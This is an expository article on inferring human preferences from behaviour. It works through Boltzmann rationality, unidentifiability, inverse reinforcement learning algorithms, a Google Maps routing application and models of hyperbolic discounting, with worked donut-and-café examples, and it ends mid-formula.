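# Inferring Human Preferences from Observed Behaviour

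## The problem: the same choices fit different wants

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to estimate from past purchases how buyers would respond to a new tax, and engineers use it to build software that suggests routes to drivers. It is also the core of *value learning*, in which an AI system learns what people want from evidence instead of receiving a written objective.

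An observer can see what people do but not what they want. Suppose someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans list three explanations: the person may wrongly believe that the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Each explanation implies a different want behind the same act. To infer the want, the observer has to assume something about how this person turns wants into actions.

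### Terms

A *situation* (technical papers say "state") is everything in the circumstances that is relevant to a choice, and an *action* is one of the things the person can do there. A *policy* describes what someone does in every situation, possibly with probabilities. One line of a policy might be "in the canteen at eleven, takes the donut with probability 0.7". A *reward function*, the formal version of "preferences", gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much the person wants it. When decisions follow one another, an action can also affect later rewards, so its *value* is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect later, usually discounted for delay. In a single choice between two snacks, value and reward are the same.

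The *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and error. A chess beginner may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but their planners differ. The planner also contains a person's false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed; an observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that the person wanted a walk. A *decomposition* of an observed policy is any pair of planner and reward function that together produce it.

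The observer can see neither the person's wants nor their planner, and so works with a *policy model*, an explicit assumption about which planners the person may have and how likely each one is. A mismatch between this model and how the person really decides is a *misspecification*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequence of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy by trial and error.

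### A donut, an apple and four planners

Suppose a person chooses between a donut and an apple many times and takes the donut 70% of the time. How much more do they want the donut?

The planner that researchers assume most often is *Boltzmann rationality*: the person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta. With two options only the difference in reward matters. Call it d, the reward of the donut minus the reward of the apple. Then

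P(donut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × d)).

Beta measures how reliably the person goes for the better option. At zero the choice is a coin toss, at a high value the person almost never errs, and below zero the person tends to pick the worse of the two. Setting P(donut) to 0.7 and solving for d gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / beta = 0.85 / beta.

With beta = 1, the donut is therefore worth 0.85 more than the apple. With beta = 2, it is worth 0.42 more, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller difference to reach the same 70%. With beta = −1, it is worth 0.85 *less*, and the person usually eats the donut because they tend to choose the option they value less.

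A fourth planner includes a habit. Half the time the person takes the donut without weighing the options, and otherwise chooses with beta = 1. Out of 100 choices, habit then accounts for 50 donuts. The other 50 choices must contain 20 donuts (40%) and 30 apples (60%), so d = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, which means the apple is worth 0.41 more than the donut.

| Assumed planner | Donut minus apple (d) | Share of donuts it predicts | Better snack for this person |
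|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, beta = 1 | +0.85 | 70% | donut |
| Boltzmann, beta = 2 | +0.42 | 70% | donut |
| Boltzmann, beta = −1 | −0.85 | 70% | apple |
| Habit half the time, otherwise beta = 1 | −0.41 | 70% | apple |

All four decompositions fit the record equally well. If 70 of 100 recorded choices are donuts, each decomposition gives that record a probability of 0.7^70 × 0.3^30, so no statistic computed from the record can distinguish between them. Ten thousand more choices of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise, but the four would still fit equally well. A quantity that the data cannot determine, however much there is, is called *unidentifiable*.

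The two planners in the table with positive beta differ only in the scale of the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann regard that kind of ambiguity as harmless, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, but scale does matter when someone has to weigh this person's snack against another person's. The reversal of sign is more serious. An assistant ordering one snack for this person should choose the donut if either of the first two rows is true, and the apple if either of the last two is. If it orders the donut and the habit row is true, the person loses 0.41 compared with the best snack available. The reward that a policy forgoes relative to the best policy is its *regret*.

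### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where the assumption enters. If the observer takes wants and planners to be independent beforehand, then

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(reward) × Σ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner),

where the sum runs over all planners in the policy model and "∝" means "proportional to". For each candidate reward function, the observer works out how probable the behaviour would be under each planner, weights the results by how plausible each planner was to begin with, and adds them up. The last factor is the one that people tend to forget. Without a prior over planners, Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the probability of the behaviour given the reward is undefined. An observer who declines to assume anything about the person's rationality has no calculation to do.

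In the donut example, suppose the observer gives a probability of 95% to beta = 1 and 5% to beta = −1, and starts with no view on whether the person prefers donuts or apples. After a long record in which the person chooses donuts 70% of the time, the observer will be 95% sure that the person prefers donuts. With a prior of 60 to 40, the observer would be only 60% sure. The choices show that the person discriminates between the snacks and how strongly, but the direction of the preference comes entirely from the prior over planners, and further choices between the same two snacks will not change it.

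In most applications, the observer assumes a single planner with probability one, so the sum over planners disappears from the formula. In the version of IRL that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the likelihood of an action is the probability that an optimal agent with the given reward function would take it, usually with some random noise added. Written this way, the formula doesn't show the planner it assumes.

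### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Someone who only wants to reproduce what the person does doesn't need to work out what the person wants. *Imitation learning* fits the policy directly from pairs of situations and actions, and it doesn't assume the actions were good. For the donut eater, it would produce a machine that takes the donut 70% of the time.

One reason to go further is that situations change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that the historical record contains almost no evidence of how Danes would behave under a low one. A copy of their past behaviour therefore could not forecast the effects of a lower tax. Economists instead estimated the preferences behind the buying and trading of cars under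 the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe to be the largest published real-world use of IRL. From 110 million Google Maps trips, researchers estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters, reflecting how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Steinhardt and Evans add that people and machines often face different tasks and can take different actions, so even a perfect record of how people drove in the 1930s would be hard for a self-driving car to learn from.

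This kind of transfer is only as good as the decomposition behind it, though. The habit model and the plain Boltzmann model with beta = 1 fit the donut eater's choices in the canteen equally well, but their predictions differ for an unfamiliar café where the old habit has no effect. There, the share of donuts should drop to 40% under the habit model but stay at 70% under the Boltzmann model.

The other main reason is to do better than the person. An imitator copies the person's errors, and the alignment researcher Christiano remarks that even a perfectly accurate model of a human only lets a machine mimic the human. To improve on the donut eater's choices, an assistant must know which donuts were mistakes, and the record of choices does not contain that information.

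How much the ambiguity matters thus depends on what the inferred wants are used for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses IRL to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations. The paper proves that the learned policy performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. A wrong account of what a competent person wants can therefore be good enough for matching their performance, but it is a poor guide for overriding their choices.

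### Where the idea comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson started the modern study of the subject with a 1938 paper. He opened it by complaining that the theory of consumer choice, though it had officially given up utility as a psychological quantity, still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Since nobody could observe utility by introspection, he saw no reason to believe claims about its shape. His alternative began with purchases. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was no more expensive *reveals* a preference for the first. Samuelson also set a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not on another occasion reveal a preference for y over x (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

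"Prefers" can be read in two ways. If it is just another word for "chooses", nobody can choose against their own preferences, so there is no need for a planner and the problem disappears. If choices are evidence of something further, mistakes are possible and the problem remains. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls Samuelson's reputation for the first, behaviourist reading misleading, because Samuelson advocated ordinal utility (a ranking of options without measured amounts) from about mid-1938. Whichever reading Samuelson held, preference inference needs the second.

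Later economists turned the idea into a test for real data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function can explain a finite list of prices and purchases exactly when the purchases satisfy a slightly relaxed consistency condition. With ordinary budgets, if any utility function fits the list (leaving aside trivial ones, such as a function that is flat everywhere), then so does one that is continuous, increasing and has diminishing returns. So we cannot tell from even a perfectly consistent shopper's purchases whether the shopper's real utility has those properties. Someone who sometimes takes the donut and sometimes the apple, with both on offer at the same price, violates the weak axiom but can still pass Afriat's test, because the relaxed condition allows ties, and a utility function that ranks the two snacks equal permits either choice. But a tie does not explain why the person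 picks the donut 70% of the time. Econometricians accounted for such uneven frequencies by adding random shocks to utility, and one common choice of shocks gives the same formula that machine learning calls Boltzmann rationality.

Machine learning came to the question separately. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed inferring the reward function of an agent from its behaviour, for humans and animals as well as machines. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which fixes the planner, but still found that a large set of reward functions fitted. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the reward functions, they used a rule of thumb that favours those under which the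 observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Uncertainty about the planner adds to this uncertainty about the reward function.

Russell later became the best-known advocate of IRL as a way to align AI, meaning to make powerful systems pursue what people actually want. Steinhardt and Evans explain that IRL is attractive partly because any record of human behaviour is potentially evidence, from web logs to history books. The idea is now used mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard RLHF method assumes Boltzmann rationality with one fixed beta, and so treats every departure from the rater's true preferences as uniform noise. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026)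 argues that the first question is whether an observer can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all.

Researchers disagree about what to assume about the planner. Much work in economics and machine learning treats people as roughly rational, with random error. Others write known biases, such as procrastination, into the policy model and infer them together with the person's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that behaviour alone can never settle the question, because any reward function fits any policy under a suitable planner. They argue that observers therefore need *normative assumptions*, premises about what counts as a mistake or a plausible want. A more optimistic group hopes to learn the decision process itself from data. Christiano thinks that defining a mistake is the whole problem, and suspects that the question of what a person "really" wants may have no well-defined answer.

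## The view that people can be treated as roughly rational

Treating people as roughly rational means assuming that they know what their actions lead to, choose well given that knowledge, and miss the best option only at random. Most of what people do in a day serves its purpose. Someone filling a kettle usually wants a hot drink, and someone waiting at a bus stop usually wants to catch a bus. An observer who reads each action as a sensible step towards something the person wants will therefore be right most of the time.

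Rawat and Rust cite two studies, Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in which economists fitted a model of rational choice to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group. These predictions support the assumption of rough rationality better than a close fit to known behaviour would, because rival decompositions can also fit known behaviour closely.

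On this view, people's errors are small enough, or random enough, to have little net effect over a long record of behaviour. The view doesn't require people to be perfect. Rawat and Rust themselves remark that the chess program AlphaZero beats every human player, so humans evidently aren't perfect optimisers. An observer who accepts the view can assume a single known planner and only needs to search over reward functions.

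### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The strictest version of the view assumes that the observed policy is exactly optimal. For example, a person might be either at home or in the park, and decide every hour whether to stay or walk to the other place. The observer sees that this person always walks to the park and then stays there. A discount factor, gamma, sets how much the person cares about later hours. With gamma = 0.5, each hour counts half as much as the one before.

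In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards would make such a policy optimal. They attached rewards to situations only, so R is a list with one number for home and one for the park. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities with which the person moves between situations when following the observed policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The value V of each situation is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

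V = R + gamma × P₁V, which gives V = (I − gamma × P₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The observed policy is optimal if no other action leads to better situations on average, so P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV everywhere. Substituting the expression for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − gamma × P₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition line by line. The condition is a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly even for many situations. For the walker it reduces to R(park) ≥ R(home), so a complete record of perfectly rational behaviour shows only that the park is at least as good as home.

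The zero reward always passes because it makes the left-hand side zero. Any constant reward also passes, since no action can then lead anywhere better. To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell maximise the total gap between the observed action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards, with every reward capped at some maximum size. With a cap of 10 and a small penalty, this rule gives the park +10 and home −10. The park's reward is higher because of the walker's behaviour, but the size of both rewards comes from the cap.

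This approach doesn't fit real people's behaviour well. If the walker stays at home for even one hour, no reward can make the park strictly better and also make every observed action optimal. Rawat and Rust report a related criticism by Ziebart and colleagues that methods that look for the widest margin treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, even though real demonstrations contain mistakes and the observer's list of features always omits something the person cared about. Most later work therefore allows for randomness, usually through the Boltzmann rule.

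Randomness in people's choices can make their preferences easier to infer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward explains any perfectly optimal behaviour but can't explain purposeful behaviour under a maximum-entropy model, because a Boltzmann chooser who values everything equally picks at random. If the observer knows beta, they can also work out how strongly a person prefers one option from how often the person picks the other, which they couldn't do if the person never erred.

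### Two derivations of the Boltzmann rule

Researchers in machine learning and in economics arrived at the Boltzmann rule (also called softmax or multinomial logit) by separate routes.

The machine-learning derivation, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced to IRL in 2008, starts from the observer's ignorance. Suppose the observer has recorded the average of some feature f of the options chosen, and many choice rules q would reproduce that average. The observer then adopts the most random of them, so as not to build in any pattern that the data don't require. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ q(a) ln q(a). To maximise it while keeping the average of f at its recorded value and the probabilities adding up to one, introduce a multiplier for each constraint, theta and eta, and set the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero:

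−ln q(a) − 1 + theta × f(a) + eta = 0, which gives q(a) ∝ exp(theta × f(a)).

This is the Boltzmann rule with theta × f(a) in place of beta times the value. For the donut eater, f is 1 for a donut and 0 for an apple. The recorded average of f is 0.7, so theta is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, the same figure the Boltzmann model gave earlier with beta = 1.

When a person makes a sequence of decisions, the observer adds up features along the whole path, such as kilometres of motorway or the number of left turns. The fitting program starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards to compute the value of each situation, then forwards to compute how often the modelled person would meet each feature. It raises the weight of any feature that the real person met more often than the modelled one, and lowers the others. It repeats these steps until the average feature counts match for the real and modelled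 person. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back from the fitting. The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole paths, which made the modelled person too fond of risk wherever luck affects the outcome. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

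The economists' derivation starts from a person who makes no mistakes at all. Daniel McFadden developed it in 1973 for single choices, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to sequences, where economists call it *dynamic discrete choice*. Each option has a value v(a) that the observer is trying to estimate, plus a shock that only the person can see. Perhaps today's apples look fresh, or the person has just had something sweet. The person always picks the option with the largest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)), then the observer can work out how often option k will win. For each possible total x, multiply the probability density that k reaches exactly x by the probability that every other option falls below x, and then integrate over x:

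P(k) = ∫ exp(v(k)) × exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)) dx, with S = Σ exp(v(a)).

Substituting u = exp(−x) turns this into exp(v(k)) × ∫ exp(−S × u) du, with u running from zero to infinity. This equals exp(v(k)) / S, which is the Boltzmann rule with beta = 1. Doubling the size of the shocks halves beta.

Economists chose the Gumbel distribution largely because it gives the integral an exact answer. Rawat and Rust call the choice restrictive, but note that with the more familiar normal distribution, the observer would have to approximate the probabilities by heavy computation. They also call the usual assumption that shocks are independent over time restrictive. Someone who gives up sugar for a month violates this assumption, because they have thirty similar shocks in a row.

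### One formula with different meanings

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models also coincide for sequences. When the size of the shocks matches the weight on entropy, the same reward function produces the same policy in both models, so no record of situations and actions can distinguish between them.

The economists' model and the IRL model still describe different people. Rawat and Rust explain that the person in the economists' model makes the best choice every time and looks random only because the observer lacks some of the facts. The person in the IRL model benefits from choosing at random, because they maximise reward plus entropy. Rawat and Rust don't see why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour, though they mention that Matějka and McKay (2015) derive the same rule for a single choice from the cost of gathering information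 about the options. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) offered a third interpretation, treating departures from the best action as slips. Their formula differs slightly from the other two in a sequence of decisions, because the modelled person values each action as if they would make no slips afterwards.

Whether the apple choices were slips or responses to shocks matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose the apple is worth 0 and the donut 0.85, with beta = 1, so the person picks the donut 70% of the time, and an assistant starts ordering a donut every time. If the apples were slips, the person used to get an average of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.60 per snack and now gets 0.85, so the assistant has helped. If the apples were responses to shocks, the person used to get an average of ln(exp(0.85) + exp(0)) = 1.21, because they took the apple on the days when it suited them better. They now get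 0.85, so the assistant has made them worse off by 0.36 per snack. Both calculations use the same observed frequencies and the same choice formula, which RLHF also assumes for people's choices between two answers.

The Boltzmann rule is popular in large part because it is easy to compute with. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the version in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that finding the weights is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a false optimum, and that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A hundred times as many demonstrations thus reduce the typical error to a tenth. The result holds even for people who don't follow the rule, but the weights then approach the closest fit within the model, which may not be what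 the person wants. The error measure also discounts errors in the weights that barely affect behaviour and ignores those that don't affect it at all.

### What stays ambiguous even if the assumption is true

Suppose the person really does follow the Boltzmann rule, and the observer has unlimited data. Three things remain undetermined.

One is scale, as the donut example showed. Another is an added constant: raising every reward by 5 makes every plan better by the same amount, so the person has no reason to change course. The third is less obvious. Choose any number h(s) for each situation s, called its *potential*, and replace the reward r by

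r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation and E stands for its average over what might happen. The person collects a bonus for arriving somewhere and pays it back on the next move. When these extra terms are added up along any path, with discounting, they all cancel except −h of the starting point, which is the same for every plan. The policy therefore stays exactly as it was. This operation is *potential shaping*, and Rawat and Rust credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the result. Adding a constant is the special case in which every situation has the same potential.

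In the walker example, gamma is again 0.5 and rewards can depend on actions. Setting h(home) = 0 and h(park) = 4 turns the first column of rewards into the second.

| Situation and action | Park lover | Walk lover |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, walk to the park | −1 | +1 |
| In the park, stay | +2 | 0 |
| In the park, walk home | −1 | −5 |

The park lover puts up with a tiresome walk to be in the park. The walk lover enjoys the way there, feels nothing in particular on arrival and hates the way back. For both, if they choose well afterwards, walking to the park is worth 0.5 more than staying at home, and staying in the park is worth 4.5 more than leaving it. An observer who sees only their behaviour therefore can't tell them apart.

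Now the council closes the park, so anyone who walks there has to turn back and ends the hour at home. The park lover stops going, since the walk has a reward of −1 and no longer gets them into the park. The walk lover sets out every hour for the +1. An observer who had chosen the wrong column would have predicted every move correctly until the park closed. Rawat and Rust make the general point that shaped rewards produce identical behaviour only while actions keep leading to the same places.

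In an extreme case of this ambiguity, the observer sets beta = 1 and defines the reward of each action as the logarithm of its observed probability, without analysing what the person wants. For the donut eater, that gives −0.36 for the donut and −1.20 for the apple. Rawat and Rust note that this "trivial estimator" always fits perfectly and that the observed behaviour is optimal under it, in their sense of "optimal". In a sequence of choices, the estimated reward generally differs from the true reward because it already includes the value of whatever the action leads to.

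To get a single answer, researchers impose a *normalisation*, an extra condition that only one of the equivalent rewards satisfies. Economists usually fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each situation, often at zero. The walker has four unknown rewards, but their behaviour gives only two independent probabilities, one per situation. Fixing one reward in each situation leaves two unknowns, which the two probabilities can determine. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who studied readers of serialised fiction, had a natural anchor action in stopping reading, which they assumed gives zero reward from then on.

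Anchors can mislead when no such option exists. For example, an economist might assume that staying put is worth zero wherever the person is. In the table, that is true only in the walk lover's column. An economist who assumed it of a park lover would fit the behaviour perfectly and then predict hourly trips to a closed park. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

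Machine-learning researchers more often restrict the form of the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (discussed below) require the rewards of all actions to add up to a fixed number, which removes the added constant. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) let the reward depend only on the situation, and proved that if the outcome of each action is also certain, their method can recover the reward up to a constant. They trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, whereas retraining with the recovered reward produced a new crawling gait. But this restriction would not fit the walker's behaviour. If only places carried rewards, the walker would be exactly as keen to go to the park as to stay there, which the observed gaps of 0.5 and 4.5 rule out.

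All this assumes that the observer knows gamma and what the person expects to happen. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real odds. An observer can instead assume what the person wants and infer what they believe. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in another study that Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used where they chose to serve to infer what they believed about their chances. They found that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. If the researchers had assumed correct beliefs, they would have had to explain the same serves by something the players wanted other than winning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that lead to a given policy when entropy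 is part of the objective, and show that observing choices under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can narrow this set.

### Choosing routes for Google Maps

Route choice suits this approach unusually well. Drivers mostly know where they are going, they repeat similar trips, and a wrong turn delays them immediately. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a network of about 200 million stretches of road. Each stretch is a situation, and the actions are the possible turns at its end. They used data from 110 million trips that people made over two weeks while navigating with the app.

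A single reward function covers every destination, which is a large part of the appeal. The researchers gave the destination a reward of zero and every other stretch of road a reward of zero or less, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty. They could then compute the penalty for each stretch once, store it, and answer requests with an ordinary shortest-path search. A learned policy would have to take the destination into account in choosing each turn. Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

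In the headline result, "quality" means the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one driven. The 16 to 24% gain is relative to an existing method that picked the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Method (driving, worldwide) | Exact match | Overlap with the driven route |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
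| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| IRL | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The 16% gain is the rise in the match rate from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, but it covers only nine test cities because two-wheeler data were not available worldwide. The system still misses the exact route about half the time, though many of its wrong predictions overlap heavily with the route taken. The measure is also biased, because the trips come from people who had directions on their screens, so a match partly reflects willingness to follow the app's earlier advice. The test measures how well the system predicts what drivers do, not whether they would have been happier with another route.

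Barnes and colleagues also compared planning methods and found that those that allow for error matched more trips. In the nine cities, with the same reward model throughout, a method that assumes drivers always take the best route matched 46.8% of car trips, while methods that assume noisy choices matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. The best of these treats drivers as weighing all possible continuations over the next ten stretches of road and assuming the best route after that. The researchers suspect that people plan similarly, looking at the near part of a journey in detail and approximating the rest.

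A learned reward can improve route recommendations without describing what people want. In one example from Barnes and colleagues, the map of Nottingham wrongly marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. The planner could not allow for an error in the map, so the reward made up for it. That was the right correction for recommending routes, but it does not mean that drivers like the gate. They acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' real preferences, even after careful filtering of the trips.

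### A person who is still learning

People often have to discover their own preferences, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they already know them. Someone new to a city tries several restaurants before settling on one, and a film fan may need a while to find out that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the rationality assumption an observer can give up and still learn something from such a person. Their observer sees the person's choices but not the rewards, and makes a new guess after every step.

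In the weaker model, the person only has to get better eventually. Suppose each lunch gives a reward between 0 and 1. The person's total regret after T lunches is how much reward they have lost compared with having the best dish every day. They are a *no-regret learner* if this total is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, for example, they may lose up to 100 over 10,000 lunches, an average of 0.01 per lunch. They can explore the menu in any way that keeps their regret within this limit.

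For such a person, the observer can simply guess that whatever they chose last time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. An assistant that acts on this guess repeats the person's choices one day late. It loses what the person lost, plus at most 1 for the first day, when it has no earlier choice to copy, so its total regret is at most 1 + f(T). With several situations, the assistant repeats the person's last choice in the same situation and has to guess without evidence once for each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the bound as |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of situations, and support it with a one-sentence extension of the same argument.

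The guarantee is about imitation. The assistant does well only because the person does, and its estimate of their rewards (1 for the last choice, 0 for the rest) contains almost no information about what they want. The paper proves that nothing much better is possible for no-regret learners in general. Suppose someone has ordered the donut every day. They may love donuts and dislike everything else, or they may not care what they eat. In both cases they have no regret, and they behave identically. Whatever the observer guesses will be far from at least one of the two reward functions, however long the record is, so in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to T. The same is true of predicting how a Boltzmann chooser with those rewards would behave. An observer can learn a no-regret learner's favourite option but not, in general, how the other options compare.

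To infer more, the observer needs the person to keep choosing inferior options in a way that reveals how much they like them. The *Boltzmann learner* does this by applying the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed beta, to their current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the truth over time. The observer can then use the donut calculation from the start of the subject to find the rewards that would produce the choice frequencies so far. Early choices made in ignorance distort the frequencies, but their share of the record shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's own total error grows no faster than √T, then with high probability the observer's grows only slightly faster, roughly as √(T log T). The observer's average error per step therefore goes to zero, and the observer recovers the whole reward function, given the normalisation on its sum.

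The result requires the observer to know beta, and the count starts only after the person has tried every option. The bound is also weak if some options are very unpopular, because rare choices give little information. The researchers conjecture that an observer could also predict the Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error of order beta × √(|A| × T), where |A| is the number of options. This bound would apply from the first step and would not depend on how rarely the person picks their least favourite dish. They have proved it neither for a single repeated choice nor for the version with several situations.

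Both models relax the requirement that the person already chooses well, but neither fits everyone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of limited minds, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know the exact value of every option to err in the right proportions. The no-regret model excludes anyone whose mistakes persist. The donut eater who acts on habit half the time, but likes apples better by 0.41, loses about 0.28 per lunch on average, and this loss doesn't shrink over the years. Under the strategy of repeating the last choice, this person will keep getting donuts 70% of the time, and an observer who solves for rewards with beta = 1 will wrongly conclude that they prefer donuts. To infer the preference for apples, the observer would have to include the habit in the policy model.

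## The view that known biases should be written into the model

The donut eater's habit is only one of the biases an observer could write into the policy model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) proposed including biases that psychologists and economists had already described.

The case for this view rests on the claim that human errors are systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long record, but a bias pushes the person in the same direction every time. Proponents give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a positive beta will conclude that this person prefers to smoke. The observer will also predict almost perfectly whether the person smokes tomorrow, and so will have no reason to suspect a mistake.

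### Hyperbolic discounting

Evans and colleagues concentrate on *time inconsistency*, the tendency to make a plan and later abandon it although nothing has changed except the date. A prominent model of it is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd),

where the constant k sets how impatient the person is. Take k = 1, with the delay in days. A payment of $100 today counts as 100 and a payment of $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same two payments count as 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

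Exponential discounting, which the rational models use, never produces such a reversal. An extra day of waiting always multiplies the reward by the same factor, gamma, whether that day is tomorrow or next month. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that only exponential discounting rules out these reversals, along with extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

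The discount formula doesn't specify how people expect to choose later. A *naive* agent assumes they will keep weighing the options as they do now, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees that they will change their mind and plans around it.

### A café beyond a donut shop

Alice is naive and has k = 1. She starts three steps from a donut shop and four steps from a vegetarian café, and the route to the café passes the shop's door. Let D be the reward of eating a donut and C the reward of eating at the café.

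| Where Alice is | Donut, discounted | Café, discounted | She favours the café if |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | D/4 | C/5 | C > 1.25 × D |
| At the donut shop's door | D | C/2 | C > 2 × D |

If Alice sets out for the café and then gives in at the door, the café must be worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much to her as the donut. For example, if the donut is worth D = 1 and the café C = 1.5, the café has the higher discounted value at the start (0.30 against 0.25) but the lower one at the door (0.75 against 1).

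A rational person who discounts exponentially compares D with gamma × C both at the start and at the door, so if she prefers the café at the start, she will still prefer it at the door. An observer who assumes Alice is rational and records where she ate will therefore draw the opposite conclusion, that she prefers donuts.

The lower limit of 1.25 holds only if the observer knows that Alice set out for the café, because the first three steps are the same for both destinations. In the version Evans and colleagues used, a second branch of the donut shop stands closer to the start in another direction. Someone who wanted a donut would have gone there, so Alice's route is evidence that she was heading for the café. If that branch is two steps away, she must also have preferred C/5 to D/3, which narrows the range to 1.67–2.

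Beth has the same k but is sophisticated. Suppose only the first donut shop exists, and a six-step detour leads to the café without passing the shop. If the café is worth more than twice the donut, Beth knows she will resist temptation and takes the short route. Otherwise, she knows she would give in at the door, so she chooses between the donut at D/4 and the detour at C/7. She takes the detour if the café is worth more than 1.75 times the donut. With C = 1.5 × D, she walks straight to the donut shop. Her behaviour then looks exactly like a donut lover's, although she would get more from the café.

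### Inferring wants and biases together

The observer knows neither how much Alice likes each place nor whether she is naive. Evans and colleagues therefore describe a person by five unknowns: their beliefs about the world, their utilities (the reward function), their discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated), the constant k, and a noise level that plays the part of beta. The person picks actions by the Boltzmann rule, with the value of action a at delay d given by

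value(a, d) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + E[value(a′, d + 1)],

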